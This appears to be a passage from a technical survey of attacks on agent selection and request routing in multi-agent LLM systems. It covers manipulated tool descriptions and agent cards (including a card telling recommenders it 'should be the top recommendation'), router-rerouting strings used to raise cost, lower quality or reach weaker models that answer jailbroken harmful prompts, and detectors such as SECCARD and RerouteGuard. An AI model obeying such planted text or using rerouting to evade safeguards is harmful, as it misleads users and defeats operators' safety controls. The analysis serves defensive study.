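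A fairer test of TSA put three suitable honest tools on the list. Models chose the attacker's tool 76% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In a separate test with one honest tool and three malicious ones, models chose a malicious tool 95% of the time. TSA's success rate against Llama fell from 89% to 80% when the list had 20 tools instead of ten.

The results for GPT-5 and Qwen3.8 matter most because the attack was not tuned on either model. TSA was least effective on Qwen3.8, the newest of the three models tested. This is at most weak evidence that newer models are more resistant, since ToolHijacker and AMA lost little or no effectiveness on it.

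TSA's descriptions are restrained. One differs from the honest version mainly in its claims that the tool is reliable and gives precise results. Twenty people ranked sets of six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest ones averaged 4.03, TSA's 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but it suggests that human approval is weak protection in programs such as Cline, a coding agent that shows users a tool's description before running the tool. Automatic detectors also flagged few of TSA's descriptions.

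### Ten manipulations and one malicious card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort agent card manipulations into ten types, in three groups. The first group targets the choice of agent and consists of explicit instructions to the orchestrator, exaggerated or unsupported claims meant to raise the agent's ranking, and text aimed at an automatic checker rather than the orchestrator.

The second group misrepresents what the agent can do. A card may advertise a skill that the agent lacks or that does something other than what the card describes. It may list skills that look harmless individually but together give the agent more power than anyone intended. It may also include skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions for a weather assistant. The last four types hide a problem from automatic checks by disguising text, burying it in padding, misdirecting web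 addresses, or leaving fields incomplete or contradictory.

The taxonomy is more detailed than that of A2ASecBench, an earlier test suite with two types of attack on cards. It also includes tactics that selection experiments such as ToolTweak don't measure. Skill chaining, for instance, can cause harm after the orchestrator has chosen the agent, even if the choice was right.

Two people independently labeled the 310 valid cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found in their survey of 36.1 million domains. After discussing their disagreements, the two classified 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

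The malicious card came from emc2ai.io and advertised a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein. Its description claimed 94.7% accuracy and the industry's widest support for agent protocols, and said that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for anyone recommending cryptocurrency agents or blockchain analysis tools. That last statement reads much like the marketing copy around it because it has no imperative verb, but it is about what a recommender should do, and its likely reader is another model.

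One card in 310 is 0.3%, but one case is too few to predict a future rate. The sample also excludes cards behind a login or in a private registry. The labels describe only the cards' text. The researchers didn't test whether any orchestrator followed Einstein's recommendation, or whether the agents behind the 282 benign cards did what they advertised.

### Where advertising ends

The two labellers found it hard to separate benign cards from suspicious ones, even with written criteria. They agreed on only 22 of the 32 cards that at least one of them called suspicious. The other ten, which one labeller called suspicious and the other benign, were their only disagreements.

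Looking for commands isn't enough to identify a manipulative description, since the Einstein card works without one. Checking for false claims isn't enough either, because pasting in a description three times doesn't make it less true, and "reliable" is too vague to be false. An invented accuracy figure is plainly deceptive, but the orchestrator can't tell it from a measured one by reading the card.

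OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* avoid much of the problem by banning a good deal of ordinary advertising. They apply to every plugin in the directory that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex share. Descriptions may not compare the plugin with other products, disparage alternatives or make unverifiable claims. Tool names may not use promotional words such as "best" or "pick_me". Text that the model reads may not steer it towards one plugin over another, or suggest using the plugin more widely than its purpose warrants. Einstein's boast about protocol support would break these rules even without the sentence about recommendations.

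That is stricter than the standard for advertising to people, and the experiments give a reason for it. People usually discount a claim that a hotel is the best in Lisbon, but the models in these tests often gave such claims enough weight to change their choice. However, the rules depend on someone reviewing each listing. OpenAI requires developers to verify their identity and reviews plugins before listing them, whereas anybody can put an agent card on their own domain without review. The rules also don't cover every change that can sway a model, and would probably allow a shorter name or a more cheerful tone.

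A registry's operator could also test whether the model's choice changes when an agent's description is reworded but its stated skills stay the same. If it does, the choice depends on something other than the agent's fit for the task. This doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest owner who hires a good writer would produce the same result. The operator could use the result to judge how far to trust the model's choice and whether rewriting descriptions in neutral language would help.

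Who is harmed depends on the agent behind the description. In the ToolTweak experiments, all five tools suited the task. If they were equally good, the attacker could raise its share of requests from 20% to 82% without causing any routing regret. The other four providers would lose out, especially where they earn money per call. Sneh and colleagues compare this to search engine optimisation. If the same description belonged to a worse tool, users would lose out too, and if the tool were malicious, they could lose their data.

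### What a signature proves

Ghumare explains how an owner signs an A2A card. The owner's software first converts the card to a standard form, with fixed rules for field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs that text with a private key. The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even a word of the card since it was signed, the check fails.

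Signing cards and checking the signatures helps against attackers who tamper with someone else's card. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, lists what such an attacker could otherwise do: send the client to a different host, remove a login requirement, or add capabilities that the real agent doesn't have. Both steps are optional in AG2, so an owner may publish an unsigned card and a client may skip the check.

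The client must also know which key to expect. An impostor who copies the hotel chain's card and changes the address can sign the copy with their own key, and the signature will be mathematically valid. The client can detect the fraud from the signature only if it has already linked the hotel chain to a different key.

A signature gives no protection when the owner wrote the misleading text. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims, ranking manipulation or instructions to the orchestrator. If Einstein's owner signed the card, the signature would show that the 94.7% figure came from the owner and that nobody had altered it since, but not that anyone had measured it. The signature would tie the claim to a key, so a client that later found that the accuracy was 70% could stop trusting cards signed with that key, but the owner could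 then register another cheap domain and sign the same claim with a new one.

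## Screening agent descriptions before they are read

Since a signature doesn't show that a card's content can be trusted, a client has to examine the text itself, ideally before the orchestrator's model reads any of it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD to do this. It labels each card benign, suspicious or malicious, and the operator decides how to handle each label, for example by letting benign cards through and sending the rest to a person.

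### SECCARD's three layers

SECCARD starts with a format check. A program parses the file and discards it if it lacks any of the eight fields that A2A version 1.0 requires. This removes error pages and unrelated files, but a well-formed manipulative card can still pass, as the Einstein card did.

Format checks catch many honest mistakes. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked the cards of 65 API providers. Ten passed every test, and 41 failed at least one serious test, including cards from Cloudflare and Pinecone. Lane blames a specification that changed quickly and a lack of tools that tell owners when a card is broken. Checkers also disagree about the format. Lane counts a field called supportedInterfaces as an error, while Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list it as required. A strict format check could therefore reject well-known companies and still admit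 an attacker who had followed the specification.

The next layer applies fixed rules to the text. A program collects the wording from every part of the card, converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters, and searches for seven kinds of warning sign:

- phrases that give orders to a model
- superlatives and unsupported figures
- mentions of risky actions, such as transferring funds
- suspicious web addresses
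- hidden characters
- unusual length
- skills that share few words with the agent's description

Each sign adds points to a severity score. A card with fewer than 3 points is classified as benign, 3 to 7 as suspicious, and 8 or more as malicious. One weak sign isn't enough to flag a card, but one critical sign can be enough to classify it as malicious.

These rules take little compute, always produce the same result for the same card, and aren't vulnerable to prompt injection because no language model reads the card. They work best on manipulations that leave visible traces, such as disguised characters, padding, misleading addresses and missing fields. They can't detect whether a skill is deceptive or whether several harmless skills become dangerous in combination. They rated the Einstein card only as suspicious, because of its superlatives and unsupported accuracy figure. An attacker who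 knows the rules can also reword a card to stay below a threshold.

The last layer is a language model that judges what the card means and what its author intends. It receives the fields that influence an orchestrator, cut off at 6 KB, which is enough for the full text of more than 95% of the real cards. Markers around the text label it as untrusted. The model has no tools, memory or access to earlier conversation.

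But the judge has to read the attacker's text to assess it, so a card can carry a message meant for the judge, such as a request for a benign verdict. The judge's isolation limits the damage, since a model without tools can't send data or book a room. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a successful injection against the judge is evidence of malicious intent. An operator who sees only the verdict would miss this evidence, though, because a judge that followed the message would call the card benign.

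### Nine judges and three sets of cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges, all of which have since been superseded. The results below are for the judge without the fixed rules, so they don't show how well the layers work together.

The tests used three sets of cards. The first was the 310 real cards from the researchers' Internet survey, 28 of which the two human labellers had called suspicious or malicious. For the second, the researchers took 60 benign real cards and added ten altered versions of each, one for every type of manipulation in their taxonomy, for a total of 660. The third was 260 manipulative cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch for healthcare, legal, financial and translation agents.

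Recall is the share of bad cards the judge flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign cards it flagged. The synthetic set has no benign cards, so it has no false-positive rate.

| Judge | Real: recall | Real: false positives | Altered: recall | Altered: false positives | Synthetic: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
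| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

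GPT-5.5 had the best result, with 97.0% recall and a 1.7% false positive rate. It caught 582 of 600 altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. With only 60 originals, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 9%. The 5.0% rate measured on 282 benign real cards better indicates what an operator should expect.

High recall on the real cards doesn't by itself make a judge good. Phi-4 caught all 28 bad cards but also flagged 131 benign ones. High recall on the real cards also didn't predict high recall on the other sets. Mistral Nemo caught 27 of the 28 but only about a quarter of the synthetic cards. Stricter scoring may partly explain the difference, since a malicious card in the altered and synthetic sets counted as caught only if the judge called it malicious. But Mistral Nemo also caught only 27% of the synthetic cards labelled suspicious, where a verdict of either malicious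 or suspicious counted.

GPT-5.5 was less reliable at grading severity. It gave the exact label to 76.2% of the altered cards, compared with a recall of 97.0%. Under the scoring rule, the difference must come from suspicious cards that it called malicious, about 125 out of 300. An operator who automatically rejects cards labeled malicious and has people review only those labeled suspicious would reject many borderline cards without human review.

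Recall also depended on the type of manipulation. These are the results on the synthetic cards:

| Manipulation | GPT-5.5 | Median of nine judges | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit instructions to the orchestrator | 100% | 91% | 43% |
| Exaggerated claims meant to raise the ranking | 86% | 57% | 17% |
| Text aimed at an automatic checker | 89% | 66% | 23% |
| Misleading skills | 89% | 71% | 23% |
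| Skills that are dangerous in combination | 100% | 89% | 17% |
| Skills unrelated to the agent's purpose | 96% | 92% | 28% |
| Misdirecting web addresses | 100% | 93% | 33% |
| Disguised text | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Padding | 93% | 53% | 20% |
| Missing or contradictory fields | 67% | 60% | 13% |

The typical judge caught commands much more often than exaggerated claims. This is a serious weakness because attacks such as ToolTweak need no command. Dai and colleagues found an even larger gap in tool descriptions. A language model prompted to detect malicious descriptions flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's, which contain explicit commands, but 0.1% of the advertising-style rewrites and none of TSA's restrained claims of reliability.

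The recall figures for cards with text aimed at a checker are harder to interpret, because they don't show whether a judge that passed such a card followed the text or overlooked it. Also, no attacker revised the cards in response to a judge's verdicts. An attacker who did would probably succeed more often, as Sneh and colleagues' attacker did after optimising against their rewriting defence.

### False alarms when bad cards are rare

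An operator who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the judge's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, but also on the share *b* of cards that are bad:

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

On the real cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 bad ones and 14 of the 282 benign ones, so 64% of its 39 flags were correct.

Most of those 28 cards were only suspicious, however. Suppose an operator cares only about malicious cards and 1 card in 310 is bad, as in the survey. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the share of correct alarms is

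$$\frac{0.893\times 1}{0.893\times 1+0.050\times 309}\approx 0.05$$

If 1 in 310 cards were malicious, a registry of 100,000 would contain about 320 bad cards. The same judge would catch about 290 of them but also flag around 5,000 honest ones, so only about 5% of its alarms would be right. The 1 in 310 rate is only an illustration, since it rests on a single malicious card.

When bad cards are this rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than a few points of recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two benign real cards, so about 27% of the cards it flags would be bad under the same assumption. But it missed nearly a third of the altered cards. A registry could use a judge like this one to block cards automatically and a more sensitive judge to choose cards for human review.

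Scanners for agent skills, which people also publish in open registries, face the same trade-off. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 benign ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different configuration of Cisco's scanner flagged only 1.1% of benign skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. A simple word-frequency classifier in the same paper caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones. No detector combined high recall with few false alarms on skills from sources absent from the classifier's training data.

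Scanners often disagree, so running several can still leave an operator unsure which skills to block. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from a public registry. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Blocking every flagged skill would remove more than half the registry, while blocking only those flagged by all three would remove 0.7%. In *After the Party* (2026), a study of the OpenClaw skill registry, a scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious, which leaves people to decide what to do about nearly all of them.

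### Delimiters and rewriting

After a card passes the screen, the operator can still change how it is presented to the orchestrator's model. The easiest option is to put delimiters around the card to mark where outside text begins and ends. Keysight attributes its hotel-booking attack to a prompt that lacked a strict boundary of this kind.

Like any label on outside text, a delimiter works only as well as the model has learned to respect it. All nine SECCARD judges read the cards between the same markers, but their recall on altered cards with text aimed at a checker ranged from 20% for Mistral Nemo to 97% for GPT-5.5. The experiment had no comparison without markers, so it is unclear how much they helped. Delimiters also do little about boasts, since a model can correctly treat "Lisbon's most reliable hotel agent" as an outsider's claim and still prefer the agent because of it.

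Rewriting descriptions in neutral language removes some of their boasts. When the list included tools altered by the ToolTweak attack, Sneh and colleagues found that neutral paraphrases brought DeepSeek's choices closer to an even split for 88% of tools. For Llama 3.1, they did so for only 42%, although the attack had also been weaker against that model.

A stricter version would reduce every card to fixed fields, such as the type of service, cities covered, dates available and payment methods. The registry would discard the rest of the text and replace the agent's name with a neutral label, because ordinary paraphrasing would leave a persuasive name intact. Sneh and colleagues didn't test this, but a field that accepts only a city or a date leaves almost no room for a command.

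With such a form, an honest hotel agent that specialises in wheelchair access loses its main advantage if there is no field for accessibility. The form also doesn't stop false entries, and an invented accuracy figure may look more credible in a box marked "accuracy" than in a paragraph of marketing. The form should therefore omit quality figures unless somebody other than the agent's owner measured them. If a language model fills in the form, it has to read the original card, so it needs the same isolation as SECCARD's judge.

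### Review at registration and after changes

Human reviewers can apply rules that are hard to automate. Anthropic's *Review criteria* for its tool directory exclude descriptions that interfere with calls to other tools, contain hidden instructions or promote products. Anthropic also requires descriptions to match what the software does and forbids promises of features that don't exist. OpenAI may reject a plugin whose description leaves the tool's behaviour unclear.

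Human reviewers may miss persuasive text, as Dai and colleagues' ranking test suggested, but they aren't limited to reading the text. Anthropic's reviewers also check how a server behaves when called and whose services it uses.

Approval covers only the reviewed version, and an A2A card sits on its owner's server, where it can be edited at any time. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) describes a registry that accounts for such changes. Each agent enters as an unlisted draft and becomes publicly searchable only after it passes automatic tests and a person signs off. A new version starts as a separate draft while the old one stays in service. The registry also retests any agent whose last evaluation is more than seven days old, and demotes it if it fails. Kang and Wang tried this with six human-resources agents and mock data, and backdated some records to check that the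 system detected stale ones. The trial shows that the procedure can run, but it involved no attackers.

A weekly test alone would leave a changed card in use for up to seven days. To catch changes sooner, the registry could store a fingerprint of each screened card, a short code computed from its exact text. The client would recompute the fingerprint before using the card and send any changed version back for screening. Screening with GPT-5.5 as the judge took an average of 4.5 seconds per card, which is acceptable for occasional changes but slow if repeated for every candidate on every request.

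Signatures can support this check. According to AG2, a signature travels with the card, so a client can verify a copy from a cache or registry, or one fetched directly. Changed text still needs screening, even with a valid signature. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that adds a public log of registrations and certificate fingerprints, so that nobody can silently alter an agent's identity record. The registry also checks that an applicant controls its domain. Neither measure tests whether the agent's claims about its abilities are true.

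### A benign card and a harmful agent

SECCARD examines only a card's text, so a benign verdict means only that it found nothing suspicious in that text. A hotel agent with two plain sentences on its card could pass all three layers and then copy every guest's passport number.

The orchestrator might not detect this even after the booking. As Dai and colleagues explain for tools, a model receives only the returned message, so a correct confirmation can hide whatever else happened during the call. Checking the card again wouldn't help if the operator had replaced the software behind it without changing the card's text, because the fingerprint would still match.

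## Routers that sort incoming requests

The attacks covered so far put misleading text into the descriptions of agents and tools. An attacker can also change the request instead. The best-studied target is a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. An orchestrator may divide the parts of a job between models in the same way.

### Scores, thresholds and cost

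In the simplest design, the router chooses between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one. A small classifier gives each request *x* a score *S(x)* for how much it needs the strong model, and the router compares the score with a threshold τ:

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}\text{weak model} & \text{if } S(x)<\tau\\ \text{strong model} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To choose τ, the operator scores a sample of typical requests and finds the value that sends an affordable share of them to the strong model.

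Suppose 1,000 requests cost $1 on the weak model and $10 on the strong one, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The operator can afford to send 30% of requests to the strong model, so it sets the threshold τ at 0.7. The table shows what happens if added text shifts every score by the same amount.

| Shift in scores | Sent to the strong model | Cost per 1,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 10% | $1.90 |
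| None | 30% | $3.70 |
| +0.2 | 50% | $5.50 |
| +0.7 | 100% | $10.00 |

The downward shift saves money, but the weak model now answers 200 requests that the operator meant for the strong one.

The threshold controls costs only while real requests get scores similar to those of the sample used to set it. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) set thresholds using general chat questions and found that, even without an attacker, the routers sent about 98% of exam and maths questions to the strong model.

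### One string for every request

Shafran and colleagues then attacked four open-source routers. The first compares a request with past requests for which people had ranked the models' answers. The second uses matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each model and combines it with the request's vector to predict how well that model will answer. The third is a classifier built on BERT, a small, older language model. The fourth is a Llama-3-8B model trained to rate a request's difficulty from 1 to 5.

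The attack program starts with a string of ten tokens, tries random replacements for one token at a time, and keeps whichever version the router scores highest. It does this without any request attached, so the attacker can put the finished string in front of any question. Tuning a string took at most about half an hour on one graphics processor.

The strong model was Llama-3.1-8B and the weak one was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B. The thresholds were meant to send half the requests to each. The table gives the share of requests normally sent to the weak model that moved to the strong one.

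| Router | Open-ended questions | Exam questions | Maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to past requests | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B rating | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No request moved the other way, so the attacker could safely add the string to everything.

In these white-box results, the attacker could see the target router's scores. When the attacker tuned a string on one router and used it on another, the average success rate fell from 94% to 70%. On exam questions, the transferred strings succeeded 16% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair of routers.

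Plain instructions to treat a request as complex were much less reliable. They worked in a few cases, but they never made the matrix factorisation router upgrade a request, and it sent many hard requests to the weak model instead. These routers only score the text, so a command affects the score only through its wording.

The added string seldom confused the model that answered. In a few answers, the model remarked on a jumble of characters and then dealt with the question. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct maths answers rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. A customer who pays a flat price per request would therefore get better answers at the operator's expense.

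Shafran and colleagues also tried their 40 strings on commercial routing services, without tuning them further:

- Unify normally sent 49% of the test questions to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral. The strings moved 79–91% of the Mixtral questions to GPT-4o, and the total cost rose about 1.7 times.
- OpenRouter normally sent 96% of questions to Llama-3-70B. Nine of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold. The other strings had no effect.
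- NotDiamond moved only 15–21% of the questions it would normally have sent to Mixtral.

NotDiamond already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, so only about 13 of the 72 could move there, which may explain why it looks the most robust. The tests date from around November 2024, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

The same weakness can exist inside a single model. A mixture-of-experts model has an internal router that sends each token to a few of the model's component networks, and *Misrouter* (2026) shows that the wording of a request can steer that router.

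### Raising cost, lowering quality and avoiding safeguards

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three attacker goals: sending easy requests to the strong model to waste money, sending hard requests to the weak model to worsen the answers, and sending harmful requests to whichever model refuses less often. For the first two, the paper assumes the attacker intercepts somebody else's request and adds text to it. In a multi-agent system, any agent that rewrites a request before passing it on could do the same.

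The tests used the same four router designs, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. In each table cell, the first figure is the attack success rate when the attacker can see the router's scores. The second is the rate when the attacker can't see them and instead has a language model write text with the typical features of hard or easy requests.

| Router | Raise cost (maths) | Lower quality (maths) | Reach the weak model (harmful requests) |
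| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to past requests | 90% / 79% | 71% / 18% | 45% / 10% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% / 63% | 95% / 77% | 92% / 63% |
| BERT classifier | 99% / 90% | 74% / 39% | 23% / 14% |
| Llama-3-8B rating | 86% / 41% | 10% / 30% | 9% / 36% |

Pushing requests to the stronger model was generally easier than pushing them to the weaker one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding any text, especially rare words, makes a request look more complex. Some strings meant to lower the Llama router's score instead sent more requests to GPT-4o.

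The attack with access to scores rerouted 90% of the maths problems, although it raised the similarity router's estimates by an average of only 1.6 percentage points. Such a small shift can work because that router's scores lie close together, so many requests sit just below the threshold.

The attack greatly reduced quality where the two models differed most. GPT-4o solved 58% of the maths problems and Mixtral 14%. With the matrix factorisation router choosing between them, 38% of answers were normally correct, and the attack cut this to 15%.

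For the safety test, Zhang and colleagues used 250 harmful prompts, most of them disguised with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to answer what it should refuse). GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. When the matrix factorisation router chose between the two models, the share was 42.8% without an attack on the router and 73.4% with one. About half of the increase over GPT-4o alone came from ordinary routing, which sent half the harmful prompts to Mixtral even without an attack. Making the router attack-proof would not have prevented that part of the increase.

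### Detecting the added text

A filter for improbable text can catch strings of random tokens. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught 97% of altered requests and flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Attackers can largely avoid it by using text that reads more naturally. Asking a language model to inspect or paraphrase each request might work better, but the expense could cancel the router's savings. A majority vote of four routers didn't help in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because the same text misled most of them.

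RerouteGuard, Zhang and colleagues' detector, runs before the router. It is a small language model trained on pairs of requests to judge whether both belong to the same group, ordinary or altered. It compares each new request with four known ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons indicate a mismatch. Comparing requests reduces false alarms, since a version that judged each request alone flagged more than 85% of ordinary exam and maths questions.

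On four sets of test requests, half of them altered, the detector was 99–100% accurate and reduced the success rate of cost attacks to zero. It took 0.009 seconds per request, compared with 0.04 to 8 seconds for the routers. The strings in the test were new to the detector, but they came from the same three attack methods as its training examples, so the results are little evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar ones. When the attacker tuned against both the detector and the router, the success rate stayed at zero if the attacker saw only their scores, but rose to 26–32% with full access to both.

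The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of genuinely complex requests, the ones that most need the strong model. Zhang and colleagues report its average false-positive rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. As with agent cards, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare.

The operator therefore needs a careful rule for flagged requests. Rejecting them turns away honest users. Sending them to the weak model, an option Shafran and colleagues mention, protects the budget but helps an attacker who wanted to reach that model because its safeguards are weaker.

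### When a request and a compromised agent must meet

Routing can also determine whether two harmless-looking pieces of text reach the same agent. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies systems that split a request into parts and send each part to a different agent. The attacker puts a key phrase in one part of the request and hides text in the instructions of one compromised agent. The attack is meant to work only if the part with the key phrase reaches that agent.

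Its chance of success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{key reaches the agent})\times P(\text{hidden text takes effect})$$

In the simulation, the compromised agent receives a part of a request that concerns the user's account with probability α. If that part also contains the key, the probability rises to α + ρ, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose α is 0.4 and the hidden text takes effect 80% of the time when the key reaches the compromised agent. With no routing bias (ρ = 0), the attack succeeds in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of attempts. If ρ is 0.3, the success rate rises to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

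Arif and colleagues tested three small models, each with agents connected in three different ways. They then optimised the routing bias and the positions of the key and the hidden text.

| Model | Average success before | Average success after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 23% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 65% |

An attack counted as successful if a marker word appeared in the compromised agent's output, so the experiment measured activation rather than actual harm. The attacker could also set ρ directly, whereas on a real system they would have to find wording that sways the router, and nobody knows how large a bias that would give. The two pieces were meant to be harmless apart, and Arif and colleagues describe activation without both as near zero, but in some optimised configurations the hidden text alone produced the marker 20–50% of the time.

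Several standard safety classifiers, which examine one message at a time, detected far fewer of the optimised attacks than of the unoptimised ones. A detector that scans the request doesn't receive the hidden text, and a review of the agent's instructions may not include the key.

An operator could reduce ρ to zero by having ordinary code assign account tasks to a fixed agent, whatever the wording of the request. But if the attacker has compromised that agent, every account task will reach it, so the operator would still need to limit what the agent can do with its tools.

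### Rerouting in deployed products

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose among several variants of the model. Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance and that many people blamed the router.

The security company Adversa AI then claimed that users could add certain phrases to a request to make the router send it to an older or weaker model, according to SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability*. Jailbreaks that GPT-5 resisted reportedly worked again on those models. Adversa inferred the switch from inconsistent replies, which is weaker evidence than a log showing which model answered. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to its reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents this as a way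 to save money, not as a response to attacks.

Developers also route requests for safety. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that sensitive or emotional messages might go to a model designed to handle them with more care (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Newer systems switch to a less capable model for some dangerous subjects. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers look for suspicious activity in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5 instead. The less capable model is safer in these cases because it can give less help to someone planning an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the weaker model was also much more willing to answer harmful requests.

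Both kinds of safety classifier can flag legitimate work, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own. If a classifier also reads the web pages an agent fetches, an outsider might have another way to lower the agent's quality, because suspicious-looking text on a page could trigger a switch during a legitimate job. The developers' documents give no measurements of this.

A page that triggers a downgrade could also affect later turns. According to Anthropic's billing guide for developers, a reply normally carries a marker when the system switches models, but later turns may go straight to the replacement model, and those replies carry no marker. An orchestrator that checks only for the marker would miss that the downgrade had continued.

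None of the defences against altered requests help if the routing service itself is hostile. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free services, in which one paid and eight free services inserted malicious code into the commands a model sends to its tools. The altered commands kept a valid format, so the receiving software would run them.

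### Budgets, minimum models and shared safety rules

A budget limits the damage from a cost attack even when nobody detects it. Shafran and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate threshold, which the router adjusts to keep that user's share of strong-model requests steady. If a user's limit is 30 in every 100 requests, added text can change which requests get the strong model but not how many do. But an honest user with 60 hard requests in every 100 would have at least half of them sent to the weaker model. The router also has too little data on a new user to set a good threshold, which an attacker can exploit by opening many accounts.

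One booking can produce requests from several agents, so the budget should belong to whoever pays for the job. The operator therefore has to pass the user's identity along. This identity also matters when a user's activity looks suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its most capable cybersecurity models, the company may suspend a single user if the application supplies an identifier for each user, but may suspend the whole organisation if it doesn't.

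A budget gives less protection against someone who alters another person's requests. The added text uses up the victim's budget by sending easy questions to the strong model, so the victim's hard questions then go to the weak model. The victim gets worse answers instead of a higher bill.

The operator can limit downgrading by setting a minimum model for each type of task, so that a payment, for example, never goes to the cheapest model. Ordinary code should enforce the minimum. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns against feeding untrusted user text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules. The same paper notes that some routers learn from records of their past decisions, so an attacker who sends many chosen requests may be able to bias later versions. A fixed minimum would still apply after such retraining.

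If a switch is unavoidable, the orchestrator should at least know about it. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. After protests, it replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, as Willison reported. Users of Opus 5 can turn automatic switching off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or choose a less capable model. For a payment, a pause is better than a silent downgrade, but an attacker who can trigger false alarms could use it to stop the job.

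Safety rules should apply equally to every model behind the router. If Mixtral had refused harmful prompts as reliably as GPT-4o did in Zhang and colleagues' test, rerouting would have left the share of harmful answers near 10%. Giving both models the same written policy may not achieve this, because one may follow it less reliably. The operator can instead run one independent check on every request before routing and another on every answer. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's co-founder, told SecurityWeek that OpenAI should put a guardrail before the router or make all its models safe, ideally both. Anthropic's fallback already has some of this protection. According to its support page, Opus has its own safety systems, which can block a request that Fable 5's safeguards have passed to it.

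## Claimed competence and measured competence

An operator can test its own models before choosing between them, but for other people's agents it often has only the figures their owners publish. The Einstein card, for example, advertised 94.7% accuracy. The simplest router would give the task to the agent with the highest advertised figure.

### The provenance paradox

Prakash simulated this rule with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven of them reported their quality accurately to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35–0.45, enough to put their claims at the top of the list. The simulation assigned 100 tasks under each of three rules:

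| Rule | Average output quality | Share of tasks given to an inflating agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash calls this the provenance paradox, because the router did worse when it followed the claims about quality than when it chose at random, with a routing regret of about 0.40 versus 0.27.

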